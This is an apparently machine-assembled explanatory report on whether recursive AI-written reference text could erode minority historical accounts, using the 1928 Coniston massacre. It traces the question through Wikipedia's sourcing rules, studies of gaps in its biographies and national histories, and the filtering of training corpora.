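# Could AI-Written Reference Text Erode Minority Historical Accounts?

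## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of existing text, much of it from encyclopedias and web pages. People now use these models to write encyclopedia articles and web pages, and some of that output ends up in the text that later models learn from. This raises the question of whether material that was already scarce becomes scarcer with each generation of models. The question is relevant to history because many events have one version that dominates the books and another that a community has kept mostly by word of mouth.

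The *dominant account* of a historical event is the version that appears most often in published text. A *minority historical account* is a group's version of the same event that is scarce in published text, whatever the group's size. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, yet *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) finds very little Javanese on the platforms that matter most for training language models. A Javanese account of a colonial war may therefore be a minority account, while the account of a small country with many publishers is not.

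### One event, once round the loop

On 7 August 1928 a Warlpiri man known as Bullfrog killed Fred Brooks, a white dingo trapper, at a waterhole near Coniston cattle station in Central Australia. Between then and mid-October Mounted Constable George Murray led armed parties that killed Warlpiri, Anmatyerre and Kaytetye people at one camp after another in the surrounding country. A government Board of Enquiry put the dead at 31 and found that Murray's men had acted in self-defence. *Time to Tell the Truth* (2018), a brochure from the Central Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landholders in the region, lists complaints that the Board heard no Aboriginal witness except a police tracker, that no lawyer represented Aboriginal people, and that the public never saw the evidence. Aboriginal families name killing places that the Board left out. Several white observers thought the true toll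 was at least twice the official one. They included Randall Stafford, who ran Coniston station and rode with the first party.

The Board's version went straight into government files and newspapers. The Aboriginal accounts passed from grandparents to children, and many reached print only decades later, in land claim evidence of the 1980s and in books such as *Warlpiri Women's Voices* (1995). The two versions disagree about more than the death toll. *Coniston Massacre*, from the Aboriginal-led education group Common Ground, holds that Bullfrog acted lawfully under Warlpiri marriage law, so in its telling the story does not begin with a crime. Aboriginal accounts also differ among themselves on whether Bullfrog had an accomplice.

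The record is thinnest for a patrol of 4 to 13 September. In the written accounts, Murray left Alice Springs to investigate cattle killings, travelled 395 miles and returned with two prisoners. The University of Newcastle's *Coniston (2)*, an entry in a database of Australian frontier massacres, quotes the historian Dick Kimber, who interviewed many people in the area. Kimber used oral histories to reconstruct seven encounters and estimated that at least 12 men died, though he conceded that no written account from 1928 mentions a shooting.

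Suppose someone writes an encyclopedia article about Coniston and trusts only documents from the time. They can report that Murray went out on the September patrol and returned with prisoners, but they could report much more if they used Kimber. Without Kimber, the encyclopedia has a *coverage gap*, meaning that it omits a subject or viewpoint, or covers it less fully than others of similar importance. The article then joins old newspapers, and perhaps the books of oral history, in a *training corpus*, the body of text from which a language model learns.

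*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of the next step, from corpus to model. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a leading model of mid-2025 that has since been overtaken, to describe one person in short subject-relation-object statements. They repeated the request for every new name that came up, ten layers deep, producing 100 million statements about 6.1 million things. When they checked 1,000 random statements against the web, 75.5% were true and 19.5% false. The *Coniston massacre* entry has 22 statements. They name Murray, give the motive as retaliation for the trapper's death, and put the number of victims at "at least 31" and "possibly over 100". None mentions oral testimony or the September patrol, or locates the killings more exactly than the Northern Territory.

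This account leaves out the testimony on which the higher figures partly rest. It doesn't simply repeat the official story, since it also omits the finding of self-defence and includes a figure well above the Board's. One should not read too much into the missing testimony, because a format of terse statements leaves little room for testimony about anything, and the same model might have written a fuller narrative on request.

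The last steps are hypothetical in the case of Coniston. If an editor published an article built on those 22 statements, the article would be *synthetic text*, meaning text that a model has written or substantially rewritten. If a developer then collected it, the next model would learn from one more page on Coniston that omits the September patrol. A *training generation* is one full cycle in which a model learns from a corpus and then writes text, some of which enters the next model's corpus.

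People are involved at several points in this circuit, and they can break it. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates a closed technical loop, in which models learn from model output, from an open social one, in which people and institutions select what persists. The two loops connect because whatever persists later becomes training data. But the social loop can have effects without any retraining. A historian who takes the 22 statements as a summary of the field may pass over the September patrol.

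### How a model learns and how it writes

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model predicts well. It has also absorbed many facts, because the fact that Murray was a constable helps to predict the word "Constable" before his name, but the procedure never checks a statement against an archive.

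*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models learn facts in proportion to how often those facts appear in their training data, and struggle with rare ones. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), calls history that appears little on today's web the "Forgotten Past", and notes that the weakness most affects communities whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

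Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. More and more of the improvement in AI now comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training can make answers more accurate and less toxic, but *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that it may also reduce the range of likely answers.

To write, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. A model might learn, for example, from a corpus in which 95 of every 100 passages on Coniston give the toll as 31 and five give it as more than 60. If the model learns these proportions perfectly and the rule draws at random according to the probabilities, about five articles in a hundred will have the higher figure. If the rule always takes the most likely token, none will. *ForTIFAI* (2025) makes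 the general point that common selection methods favour probable wording, so even a flawless model would over-represent the usual version. *Sharpening* here means any tendency of a model to produce common versions more often than they occur in its corpus.

The *tail* of a distribution consists of its rare, low-probability items. In a training corpus, the tail includes Kimber's seven encounters, misspellings, obscure football results and a fair amount of nonsense.

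*Model collapse* is the degradation of models that learn from earlier models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early form, in which a model begins to lose information about the tail, from a late form, in which its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data. In this report, "collapse" means the early form, which is the one that concerns minority accounts, unless otherwise stated. The field has no general definition of the term, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

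*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again, even though nobody intended to remove the number.

### Three kinds of loss

People who worry that AI will "erase" history can mean different things. One is *subject loss*, in which the event itself disappears. A reader finds no article on Coniston, and a model asked about it gives no information or makes something up. Another is *version loss*, in which the event keeps its article but only the dominant account remains. The September patrol could be lost this way while Coniston itself stays well known. Counting the events an encyclopedia covers would not detect version loss.

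In *access loss*, the account is still in the corpus and the model may have learned it, but the model does not produce it unless someone asks for it. A reader who types "What happened at Coniston?" gets the inquiry and the number 31, while a reader who already knows to ask what Warlpiri people say about the Hanson River gets a different answer. The GPTKB entry cannot show whether GPT-4.1 has version loss or access loss here. Telling them apart would require asking the model both questions. The difference matters because a better prompt can fix access loss but cannot recover an account that the model never learned.

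Access loss comes close to what the economist Andrew Peterson calls "knowledge collapse". *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes this as the dwindling of knowledge into an ever narrower set of ideas, and reports other scholars' fears that it could affect Wikipedia or erase the knowledge of minorities. The books may all still be in the library, but fewer people go there because the chatbot is easier to reach.

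### Where silences enter history

Historians studied missing accounts long before language models existed. In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts into narratives, and when they give the past significance in retrospect. His main case was the Haitian Revolution, which Western historians had long neglected.

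Coniston has silences at all four. No written account from 1928 records a shooting on the patrol of 4 to 13 September. The Board took almost no Aboriginal testimony and then kept its evidence from the public. A later author who worked only from the written records of 1928 would have had no killings to describe for that patrol. As for significance, Michael Bradley asks in his 2019 book on the killings why Coniston "is not part of the conversation" about Australia's history of war and large-scale death, according to a summary in AustLit, a database of Australian writing.

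AI-written reference text acts at the third moment, when facts are retrieved into a narrative. A model writing an article on Coniston can use only the facts that its corpus or a search engine supplies. The text also acts at the fourth moment, because whoever runs a machine-written encyclopedia decides, by design or default, which events get an article and how long each article is. A model cannot affect the first moment, because it cannot take statements from witnesses in 1928. The loop, which Trouillot had no occasion to consider, also affects the second moment. Once developers collect the article for the next corpus, the narrative becomes part of the archive, and a silence from the third moment reappears there.

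In *Generative AI and the Work of History*, the historian Jason Heppler (2025) doubts that a model can handle such gaps as historians do, by reading sources against the grain and asking what is missing from them. Heppler argues from experience as a historian, and no experiment backs the argument. Kimber has already read the sources on the September patrol this way, and a model that has learned Kimber's text can repeat the result, so the difficulty is greatest where no historian has yet done this work.

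Trouillot warned against taking the scheme too literally. The moments overlap in real time, and "not all silences are equal", so no single remedy will work for all of them. For example, more text about the Board of Enquiry would not supply testimony that the Board never took.

### Rarity is not truth

Some accounts are rare because they are false, though the word "silence" suggests that someone has been wronged. In an example Trouillot invents, an author produces a fake by forging Soviet documents to show that American troops massacred five hundred Gypsies in a German prison. The fake would be in the tail of any corpus, along with the testimony from the Lander River.

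AI-written reference works can spread such material too. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that Grokipedia, the AI-powered encyclopedia Elon Musk launched in 2025, cites the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, including in its entry on the false claim that Bill and Hillary Clinton are behind a series of deaths. So machine-written text does not always drift towards the mainstream, though in this case such a drift might be an improvement.

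The evidence for a minority account can vary within one event, as it does for Coniston. The Newcastle database gives the first expedition three stars for corroboration. The official count for that expedition was 17, and the database puts it at 30. Several days are unaccounted for, and University of Newcastle researchers note that Aboriginal oral records are specific about where further killings took place but less clear about which expedition was responsible. The September patrol gets two stars. Its death toll can reasonably be disputed, with Kimber's minimum at 12 and the database's figure at 30. It is much harder to doubt that killings went well beyond the official total of 31. Newspapers and files supported the Board's finding of self-defence, but frequent repetition did not make it sound, because the inquiry behind it hardly heard from the victims' people.

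Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, pairing a factual account of each with a documented revisionist one. The models mostly kept to the factual account when asked neutrally, but every model became much more revisionist when asked for the revisionist account. This pattern matches access loss, in which an account stays out of sight until someone requests it. For propaganda, that is roughly the default one would want. Whether the pattern does harm depends on the evidence for the account, which can't be judged from how often the account appears in the corpus.

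### What would have to be true

For the worry to be right in its full form, an account worth keeping has to lose ground at each of these links:

1. Encyclopedias omit the account or treat it thinly.
2. The rest of the corpus does not make up for the gap. If developers include the land claim evidence or the Newcastle database, a thin encyclopedia article matters less.
3. Models learn the rare account less reliably than the common one.
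4. Asked about the event in ordinary words, models write the dominant account more often than its share of the corpus would lead one to expect. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) states the general tendency: generated text tends to lack the rare content of the original data.
5. People publish this writing in quantity, and editors let it stand.
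6. Developers collect it for the next corpus, and it crowds out human writing. Experiments differ on this point by design. Under *replacement*, researchers discard each generation's data and train only on the newest output. Under *accumulation* they keep the old data and add to it, and some have found that models then escape collapse.
7. The loss compounds from one generation to the next, and nobody puts the account back.

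If the fifth, sixth or seventh link failed, the erosion would no longer reinforce itself, but a reader who asks a model about Coniston today could still get an answer that omits the September patrol. It would be better if the third or fourth failed, because models would then repeat rare accounts about as often as those accounts appeared in their training data. No study has followed a real minority account through successive commercial models. The evidence covers individual links, and comes partly from encyclopedias and partly from small models that researchers deliberately trained on the models' own output.

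## What encyclopedias leave out before any machine writes for them

Encyclopedias omitted minority historical accounts long before language models could write articles, so any erosion starts from a record that is already uneven. Wikipedia matters most here because volunteers write it under public rules and developers often train models on it. They do so because, as *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) points out, it is among the best text openly available. The English edition's rules, as of April 2024, are detailed enough to trace an account through them and see where they would exclude it.

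### An oral account meets the rules

Suppose Dick Kimber had never published anything about Constable Murray's patrol of September 1928. An editor who heard about the killings from a Warlpiri grandparent wants to add them to Wikipedia's article on Coniston.

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may not add a statement, even a true one, unless it has already appeared in a reliable published source. Published sources include documents in public archives and even inscriptions on tombstones. The transcript of a land claim hearing could count if an archive let the public read it, but a tape kept in a family's home could not.

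Finding a transcript would only partly solve the problem. A witness's own words are a primary source, and under the policy, editors should rely mainly on secondary sources, in which someone else has analysed the evidence. Editors also may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. This editor could report that a named woman described a killing at a named waterhole, but could not compare twenty testimonies and conclude that there had been seven encounters, which is the kind of work Kimber did.

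The policy requires several high-quality sources for claims that go against the prevailing view of the past, and it advises extra caution when a claim's supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them. That advice works well for claims that NASA faked the Moon landings, but it fits Coniston badly because the official inquiry really did hear almost nobody from the victims' side.

If Kimber publishes a reconstruction, Wikipedia editors can use it as a secondary source, but they still have to decide how much space to give it. Under Wikipedia's principle of *due weight*, each view gets space in rough proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many people hold it. If every Warlpiri family knew the story and one historian had printed it, editors would treat it as one historian's view. They can leave out the views of tiny minorities altogether, except in articles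 about those views. But due weight does not always favour the official story, because the policy treats academic work as usually the most reliable source on history, so a few modern historians can outweigh many newspaper reports from 1928.

A separate article on the September patrol would also have to meet Wikipedia's notability guideline. A subject normally qualifies if several reliable secondary sources, independent of the subject, have covered it in detail. The sources may be in any language and need not be online. Autobiographies and a subject's own website don't count, which rules out much of what a small community writes about itself. Under the guideline, Wikipedia is "a lagging indicator" that covers a subject only after the outside world has noticed it. The guideline applies only to whether a subject can have its own article, so if the patrol fell short, it could still get a paragraph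 in the article on Coniston.

Any editor can propose deleting an article through a procedure called Articles for Deletion. Anyone interested can join a discussion, lasting about a week, on whether to keep the article, delete it, merge it into another, or replace it with a link to another. An administrator then carries out the decision. The result depends on who takes part. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* cites studies estimating that about 85% to 90% of editors are men.

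An editor can apply all of these rules in good faith and still leave out the September patrol. The rules carry over any unevenness in what gets published, and editors then make their own choices about what to write and what to challenge. Kimber's publication makes it possible to tell these two causes apart, because a lack of usable sources can explain an account's absence only until a historian publishes it. If the account is still missing years later, the cause is editors' choices.

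### The oral citations project

In 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, paid for a trial of recorded interviews as sources for articles. The ethnographer Heather Ford followed the trial in *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed*. Achal Prabhala, a member of the foundation's advisory board, argued that printed books were a luxury of rich economies and that most South African languages other than English and Afrikaans had existed mainly in speech. Prabhala's team interviewed people in the South African village of Ga-Sebotlane and, by telephone, in the Indian city of Kannur. They put the recordings and transcripts on Wikimedia Commons, an online media library, and cited them in new Wikipedia articles.

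One article described surr, a game that children used to play on bare fields in northern Indian villages. Two teams of four play on a field divided into quarters, and one team tries to reach the last quarter without being touched. A man from near Ayodhya who had played it told Ford's project that it belonged to the children of field workers and low-paid labourers, mostly from disadvantaged castes. The article's references were interviews with two Indian public servants about their own experience of the game.

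The Surr article ran into trouble with nearly every rule. The project had published its own recordings, and Wikipedia largely rejects self-published material. The interviews were also primary sources. According to Wikipedia's essay on interviews, which is advice and not policy, interviews alone cannot establish that a person is notable. In February 2012, editors discussed the article on the noticeboard where they assess sources. One objected that the interviewee was a layperson who had played a game "of unknown notability", and another that Prabhala was not a professional ethnographer.

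The argument moved to a mailing list for the whole Wikimedia movement, where fourteen editors failed to agree within a week. Meanwhile, opponents attached warning labels to the article, cut text from it and removed the links to the recordings. When Ford studied the article, its only linked citation was a newspaper story about surr. The game still had a short article ten years after the project, but readers could no longer use it to find the accounts of people who had played.

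Prabhala finished the project bitterly disappointed. The rules stayed as they were, partly because changing them requires a consensus and none formed. The deeper reason, according to Ford, is that many editors think of themselves as passive curators who only summarise what experts have written. Citing a villager would have meant deciding for themselves who counted as an expert, though Ford points out that they already do this whenever they accept one source and reject another.

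The disagreement continued in 2013, when *Recent research*, in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper The Signpost, reviewed a draft book chapter about indigenous knowledge. One reader thought oral citations broke the verifiability policy outright, while another would accept them if a reliable recording existed. A later Wikispore planning page, *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, still lists oral knowledge among the forms that do not fit Wikimedia's citation practices.

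### What the source rules keep out

The opponents had reasons besides snobbery. Ziko van Dijk, a long-standing Wikimedia volunteer with a doctorate in history, wrote on the mailing list that witnesses are very unreliable, usually without meaning to be, and that one person's account may not hold for anyone else. He thought it was a scholar's job to record several people and compare what they say. Ting Chen, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, replied that scholars cannot pay attention to everything.

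Both were right, but they disagreed about who should compare the accounts. Kimber's account of the September patrol is credible largely because it rests on many interviews. A single recording, cited by an editor who had never met the speaker, would be much weaker evidence. But if no scholar ever studies the testimony, van Dijk's rule leaves the account out, however good the testimony is. The warning about witnesses also applies to Murray, who had a strong reason to leave a shooting out of a report on his own patrol.

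Wikipedia's notability guideline requires reliable sources to keep the encyclopedia from passing on gossip and hoaxes. An open encyclopedia needs this protection more than a closed one because a forger can create an account as easily as someone recording their family's history. Editors cannot tell whether a massacre happened from how sincerely someone describes it. The verifiability policy also forbids editors to cite Wikipedia itself, or publications that rely on it, so that an error cannot be used as evidence for itself. This is a small safeguard against the kind of loop that language models may create.

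The rules are therefore worth keeping in some form. They have a cost, which falls mostly on people whose past nobody has published.

### Counting the missing people

Nobody can count the versions of events that an encyclopedia lacks, because no full list of them exists. People are easier to count, and some of the best measurements compare biographies of women and men. Women are not a minority, and a missing biography is subject loss rather than version loss, but the figures still help to separate the effect of sources from the effect of editors.

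On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of English Wikipedia's biographies (435,186 of 2,135,812) were about women, up from 15.53% in October 2014. These figures come from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write women's biographies. The share rises slowly because only about 28% of the biographies added in 2025 were about women. The gap is wider for earlier periods, and Huq and Ciampaglia cite research that found women were the subjects of just 5% to 10% of the biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries.

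Published sources are uneven too. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* covers 190,350 biographical articles that the Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals, listed between 1945 and 2014. Over 90% were about men at the start of the period. The share about women rose to around 20% by the 1970s and then stayed there. An encyclopedia that followed such journals would have about four biographies of men for every one of a woman. Wikipedia's ratio is close to that, but this may be a coincidence, because many of its biographies are of athletes, who seldom appear in scholarly journals.

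Athletes turn out to distort the total a good deal. The Women in Red page reports an analysis by Andrew Gray, published in August 2023, of biographies of living people on English Wikipedia:

| Decade of birth | Women, all biographies | Women, athletes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 18.1% | 21.2% |
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

Athletes account for the whole gap among people born in the 1990s, but most of the gap among those born in the 1930s remains after Gray removes the athletes. A single percentage for all of Wikipedia hides this difference, and the older groups matter more for history.

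None of these totals shows how many women *should* have a biography. A census of one profession avoids this problem because researchers can look up everyone in it. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading US research universities. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography. By 2022 the difference had reversed. In 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026). Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. On average, the women with biographies had shorter careers and fewer citations than the men with biographies.

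Bayer and Czarking0 also cover a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany. Women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues to have an article on German Wikipedia, while gender made no difference in other fields. Professional networking and social media activity predicted having an article, and press coverage had a small effect, but the number of papers a professor had published was not a predictor. Both studies suggest that coverage depends a good deal on whether somebody takes an interest, though neither proves what caused an article to appear.

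The biology figures are good evidence that editors were responsible for part of the earlier gap, since a determined group of them closed it. There is less reason for hope about the September patrol. A professor at a research university has a list of publications and perhaps some press coverage, so a volunteer can write the article in an evening. Even a large group of volunteers could not have written one about the patrol before someone published the testimony.

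Editors may also influence coverage through deletion. Huq and Ciampaglia studied the deletion process for biographies from January 2001 to November 2023 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They measured how long a biography lasted before an editor nominated it for deletion, and how long the discussion then took to reach each possible outcome. Editors nominated biographies of women sooner than biographies of men, but took longer to agree to delete the women's biographies, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the discussion.

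Earlier work fits this pattern. Francesca Tripodi examined 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Huq and Ciampaglia report that she found women's biographies were more likely to be nominated and also more likely to survive nomination, which suggests that editors too often doubted women who met the standard. *"Too Soon" to Count?*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, summarises a study of academics by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi. The study found that editors were more likely to delete biographies of women and people of colour even when their subjects had at least as much online presence as white men. Online presence is only a rough stand-in for notability, though, because many search results may contain no reliable source. Worku and colleagues found no systematic bias in the final decisions on articles about topics that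 interest men or women. The evidence is therefore stronger for bias in which articles editors nominate than for bias in their final decisions.

Huq and Ciampaglia found that discussions about historical figures tended to end in a merger or a redirect, and that women's biographies were merged into men's more often than the reverse. This is the biographical finding closest to version loss, because a woman's name may survive but only as part of a man's biography.

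### National histories in thirty languages

The broadest measurement of historical coverage is an older study, *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017). In July 2016, the researchers collected the "History of X" article for each of the 193 United Nations member states from 30 language editions, along with every article it linked to. This produced 773,121 articles, including 14,927 for Italy and 394 for the Federated States of Micronesia. Software then extracted every mention of a year from 1000 to 2016, about 17 million in all.

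To find the periods that each country's articles emphasise, the researchers needed to know what an even treatment would look like. They pooled the dates of all countries and drew from the pool as many dates as the country had, 1,000 times over. This gave an expected number of dates for each decade. They compared it with the real number using a z-score:

z = (observed dates − expected dates) / standard deviation of the simulated counts

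A score above 6 meant that a country's articles mentioned a decade far more often than chance would explain. The method adjusts for how much coverage each country has, so Micronesia does not score lower than Italy just because it has fewer articles.

In every edition, between 60% and 80% of the dates fell after 1800. Western European countries had high coverage throughout the medieval and early modern periods. Most African countries formed a single cluster that emphasised colonisation and decolonisation. Coverage of Australia and New Zealand peaked in the 1760s to 1780s, with James Cook's voyages, and coverage of the Americas had no peaks before Columbus. Countries outside Europe tended to get more attention when they had more contact with Europeans.

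The date count can miss oral history. A story that begins "when my grandmother was a girl" contains no four-digit number, so the software would record nothing, however long the article was. Samoilenko and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less precise where exact dates are unknown. This may explain some of the silence before Columbus. All 30 languages are also native to Europe, which makes a European emphasis less surprising, although English and Spanish have many speakers elsewhere. A 2025 study of philosophers, which Bayer and Czarking0 list, included the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese editions and still found Western philosophers over-represented among the most influential. It measured influence through the links between articles, and it is hard to say what the right proportion would be.

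The 30 editions' timelines for each country were more alike than one might expect. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), Samoilenko and colleagues found typical differences between 0.06 and 0.16, so a reader who switches from English to Polish will generally find the same decades prominent. Some pairs of editions differed much more. The Russian edition, for instance, had fewer dates for China during the split between Moscow and Beijing.

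Articles can agree on dates but disagree about what happened. An article that accepted the Board of Enquiry's finding of self-defence at Coniston and one that rejected it would both mention 1928, so somebody has to read the articles to detect version loss. Samoilenko and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison in which Brendan Luyt did this. He found that Wikipedia's history of Singapore followed the dominant political narrative, while its history of the Philippines, produced under the same rules, also included alternative views.

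### When the sources exist and editors disagree

Two disputes show how editors handle history that scholars have already written about. In a 2023 essay for Slate's Future Tense section, Kyle Keeler described an argument over the Wikipedia article on Andrew Jackson, the US president who forced Native American peoples from their lands. An editor called FinnV3 objected to how the article treated removal. Display name 99, the editor who had contributed the second-largest share of the text, replied that Jackson had wanted Native people to be treated well and that removal, though tragic, had been necessary. After months of argument, editors added the words "ethnic cleansing" to the article.

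Keeler regards this as typical. In the essay, part of which History News Network published, Keeler argues that articles on US history generally follow one strict interpretation, misrepresent scholarship and erase Native voices. Keeler chose which disputes to discuss, so they cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that a lack of books was not the obstacle in Jackson's case. A persistent editor, FinnV3, eventually got the article changed, but articles that draw less attention may have no such editor.

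The other dispute concerns the Holocaust in Poland. Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, accused a group of committed editors of spending a decade promoting a version of events favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists. They argued that English Wikipedia's articles played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews. The Panther, a student newspaper, reported in *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia's historical accounts* that the two historians examined dozens of articles and hundreds of the pages where editors argue and appeal. Nathan TeBlunthuis reviewed the essay in The Signpost's research newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023) and accepted that it had shown Wikipedia to be systematically misleading on the subject.

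Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that settles the worst disputes, opened a case in response. It considered only how editors had behaved and declined to rule on the history. *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023) reports that the committee found good conduct as well as bad, including efforts to build consensus on difficult issues. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the committee's final decision banned three editors from the topic but did not ban anyone from Wikipedia. Klein criticised the refusal to look at content. *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* (Klein, 2023) complains more broadly that thousands of editors, hundreds of administrators and a paid staff of 700 protect readers less well than most people assume.

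The committee also tightened the rules on sources for this topic. If anyone removes a source that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without first getting agreement. This should make it harder to support an article with nationalist pamphlets, but it could also keep out a survivor's memoir from a small press. A similar rule could exclude a year of interviews in Ga-Sebotlane, but loosening the requirements for oral testimony could help dishonest witnesses as well as honest ones.

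Neither dispute supports the idea that Wikipedia merely reflects what scholars publish. If Grabowski and Klein are right, a few stubborn editors kept articles at odds with the scholarship for years. Editors can therefore give an account a smaller or larger share of the text than it has of the sources.

### The printed baseline

Printed encyclopedias were also incomplete. Their editors chose the subjects and commissioned experts to write about them, within a fixed number of pages. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, editors need not worry about space, so Wikipedia can include many subjects that a printed work had to leave out. Readers who noticed a gap in a printed work could not fill it. The older encyclopedias worked according to Van Dijk's rule that scholars must come first, so they would not have covered surr until an ethnologist had written about it.

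In a 2011 comparison with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, cited by Huq and Ciampaglia, Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue found a significant lack of women's biographies on Wikipedia despite its broad coverage otherwise. Samoilenko and colleagues found that Wikipedia's volunteers had reproduced the Eurocentrism of academic history, even though anyone could contribute.

An AI-written article should be compared with the articles people were already writing. If a model omits the September patrol from an article on Coniston, and the human-written article also omitted it, the model has preserved an existing gap.

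## How text is chosen for training and how models learn rare facts

The rest of the web may not make up for a gap in Wikipedia, because developers use software to discard most web pages before training, and models do not retain every fact in the rest.

### What the filters removed from C4

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Google researchers filtered its April 2019 copy to make a corpus called C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with the text the filters had removed.

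One filter dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting obscenities. In a sample of 100,000 dropped pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list included "sex", so the filter would also have dropped a sober history of the Australian frontier that discussed sex between settlers and Aboriginal women.

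Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to guess the variety of English on each page. The word list had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because the model was trained on tweets. If it associated swear words with African American English, the pages it gave that label were already more likely to contain a listed word. Even so, Dodge and colleagues were right to advise against filtering by word list, since a list cannot distinguish an obscene page from a medical one.

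C4 was also skewed toward pages hosted in the United States, which made up about half of a sample. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the US, though Nigerian authors may well use American hosts. The corpus also contained machine-written text well before ChatGPT existed. Its largest single source was Google's patent website, which includes machine translations of foreign patents.

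### A page's route through a recent pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, where Dodge worked, publishes the recipes for its own models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of web documents left after each step:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters, including a check for English | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
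| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the main training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the training mix, although many of the others were copies. No study has traced a real minority account through these steps, but the rules show where one could be excluded.

Before filtering, software extracts the main text from each page, leaving out code and menus. If a page consists of a recorded interview with a two-line caption, only the caption is left, so a filter for very short documents would remove the page. Another filter removes pages with too much repetition, which is common in spam but also in testimony given through an interpreter.

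An account in a land claim report is more likely to be in a PDF, and the institute handled PDFs separately. Its software collected 238 million of them, starting from academic sites, and kept 108 million. A filter removed documents that linked a named person to personal details, such as where they lived, unless the document was a type meant for the public. This makes sense for bank statements, but a land claim transcript also consists largely of named people explaining where their families lived. The transcript would be kept only if a small model classified it as a public record based on its first 5,000 characters.

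The institute kept only English text, so it would have discarded a page in Warlpiri regardless of quality. Multilingual corpora include more languages, but their makers still need software to recognise each one. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They chose a classifier with 1,880 labels over a common one with 176, because software either drops pages in a language it has no label for or mislabels them as another language.

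They also had to decide how confident the classifier must be before they would keep a page. A single cut-off for all languages would be unfair to those with close relatives, which the classifier easily confuses. They therefore set a cut-off for each language from its own scores:

cut-off = median confidence − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 produced the best models, even though it removed almost 65% of the pages that the classifier had labelled Swahili.

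Language filters are more likely to remove or downgrade text that mixes languages. *PashtoCorp* (2026) discarded any document with less than 70% of its words in Pashto script, which removed passages that switch between languages. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) checks the language twice and then lowers a document's quality score for text in any other language. An elder's testimony that moves between Warlpiri and English might fail a test for either. Some English filters have become less strict, though. C4 required 99% confidence that a page was in English, while *CuraWeb* (2026) requires only 50%.

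Removing copies, or deduplication, can help a minority account. Suppose 200 sites carry the same newspaper summary of the Board of Enquiry's findings and one carries Dick Kimber's reconstruction. After deduplication, each text appears once. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the dominant account also appears in many different wordings, which deduplication leaves in place. The institute's software also detects passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly a short paragraph, that occur in several documents. If ten pages quote the same testimony, it can cut the quotation from nine of them.

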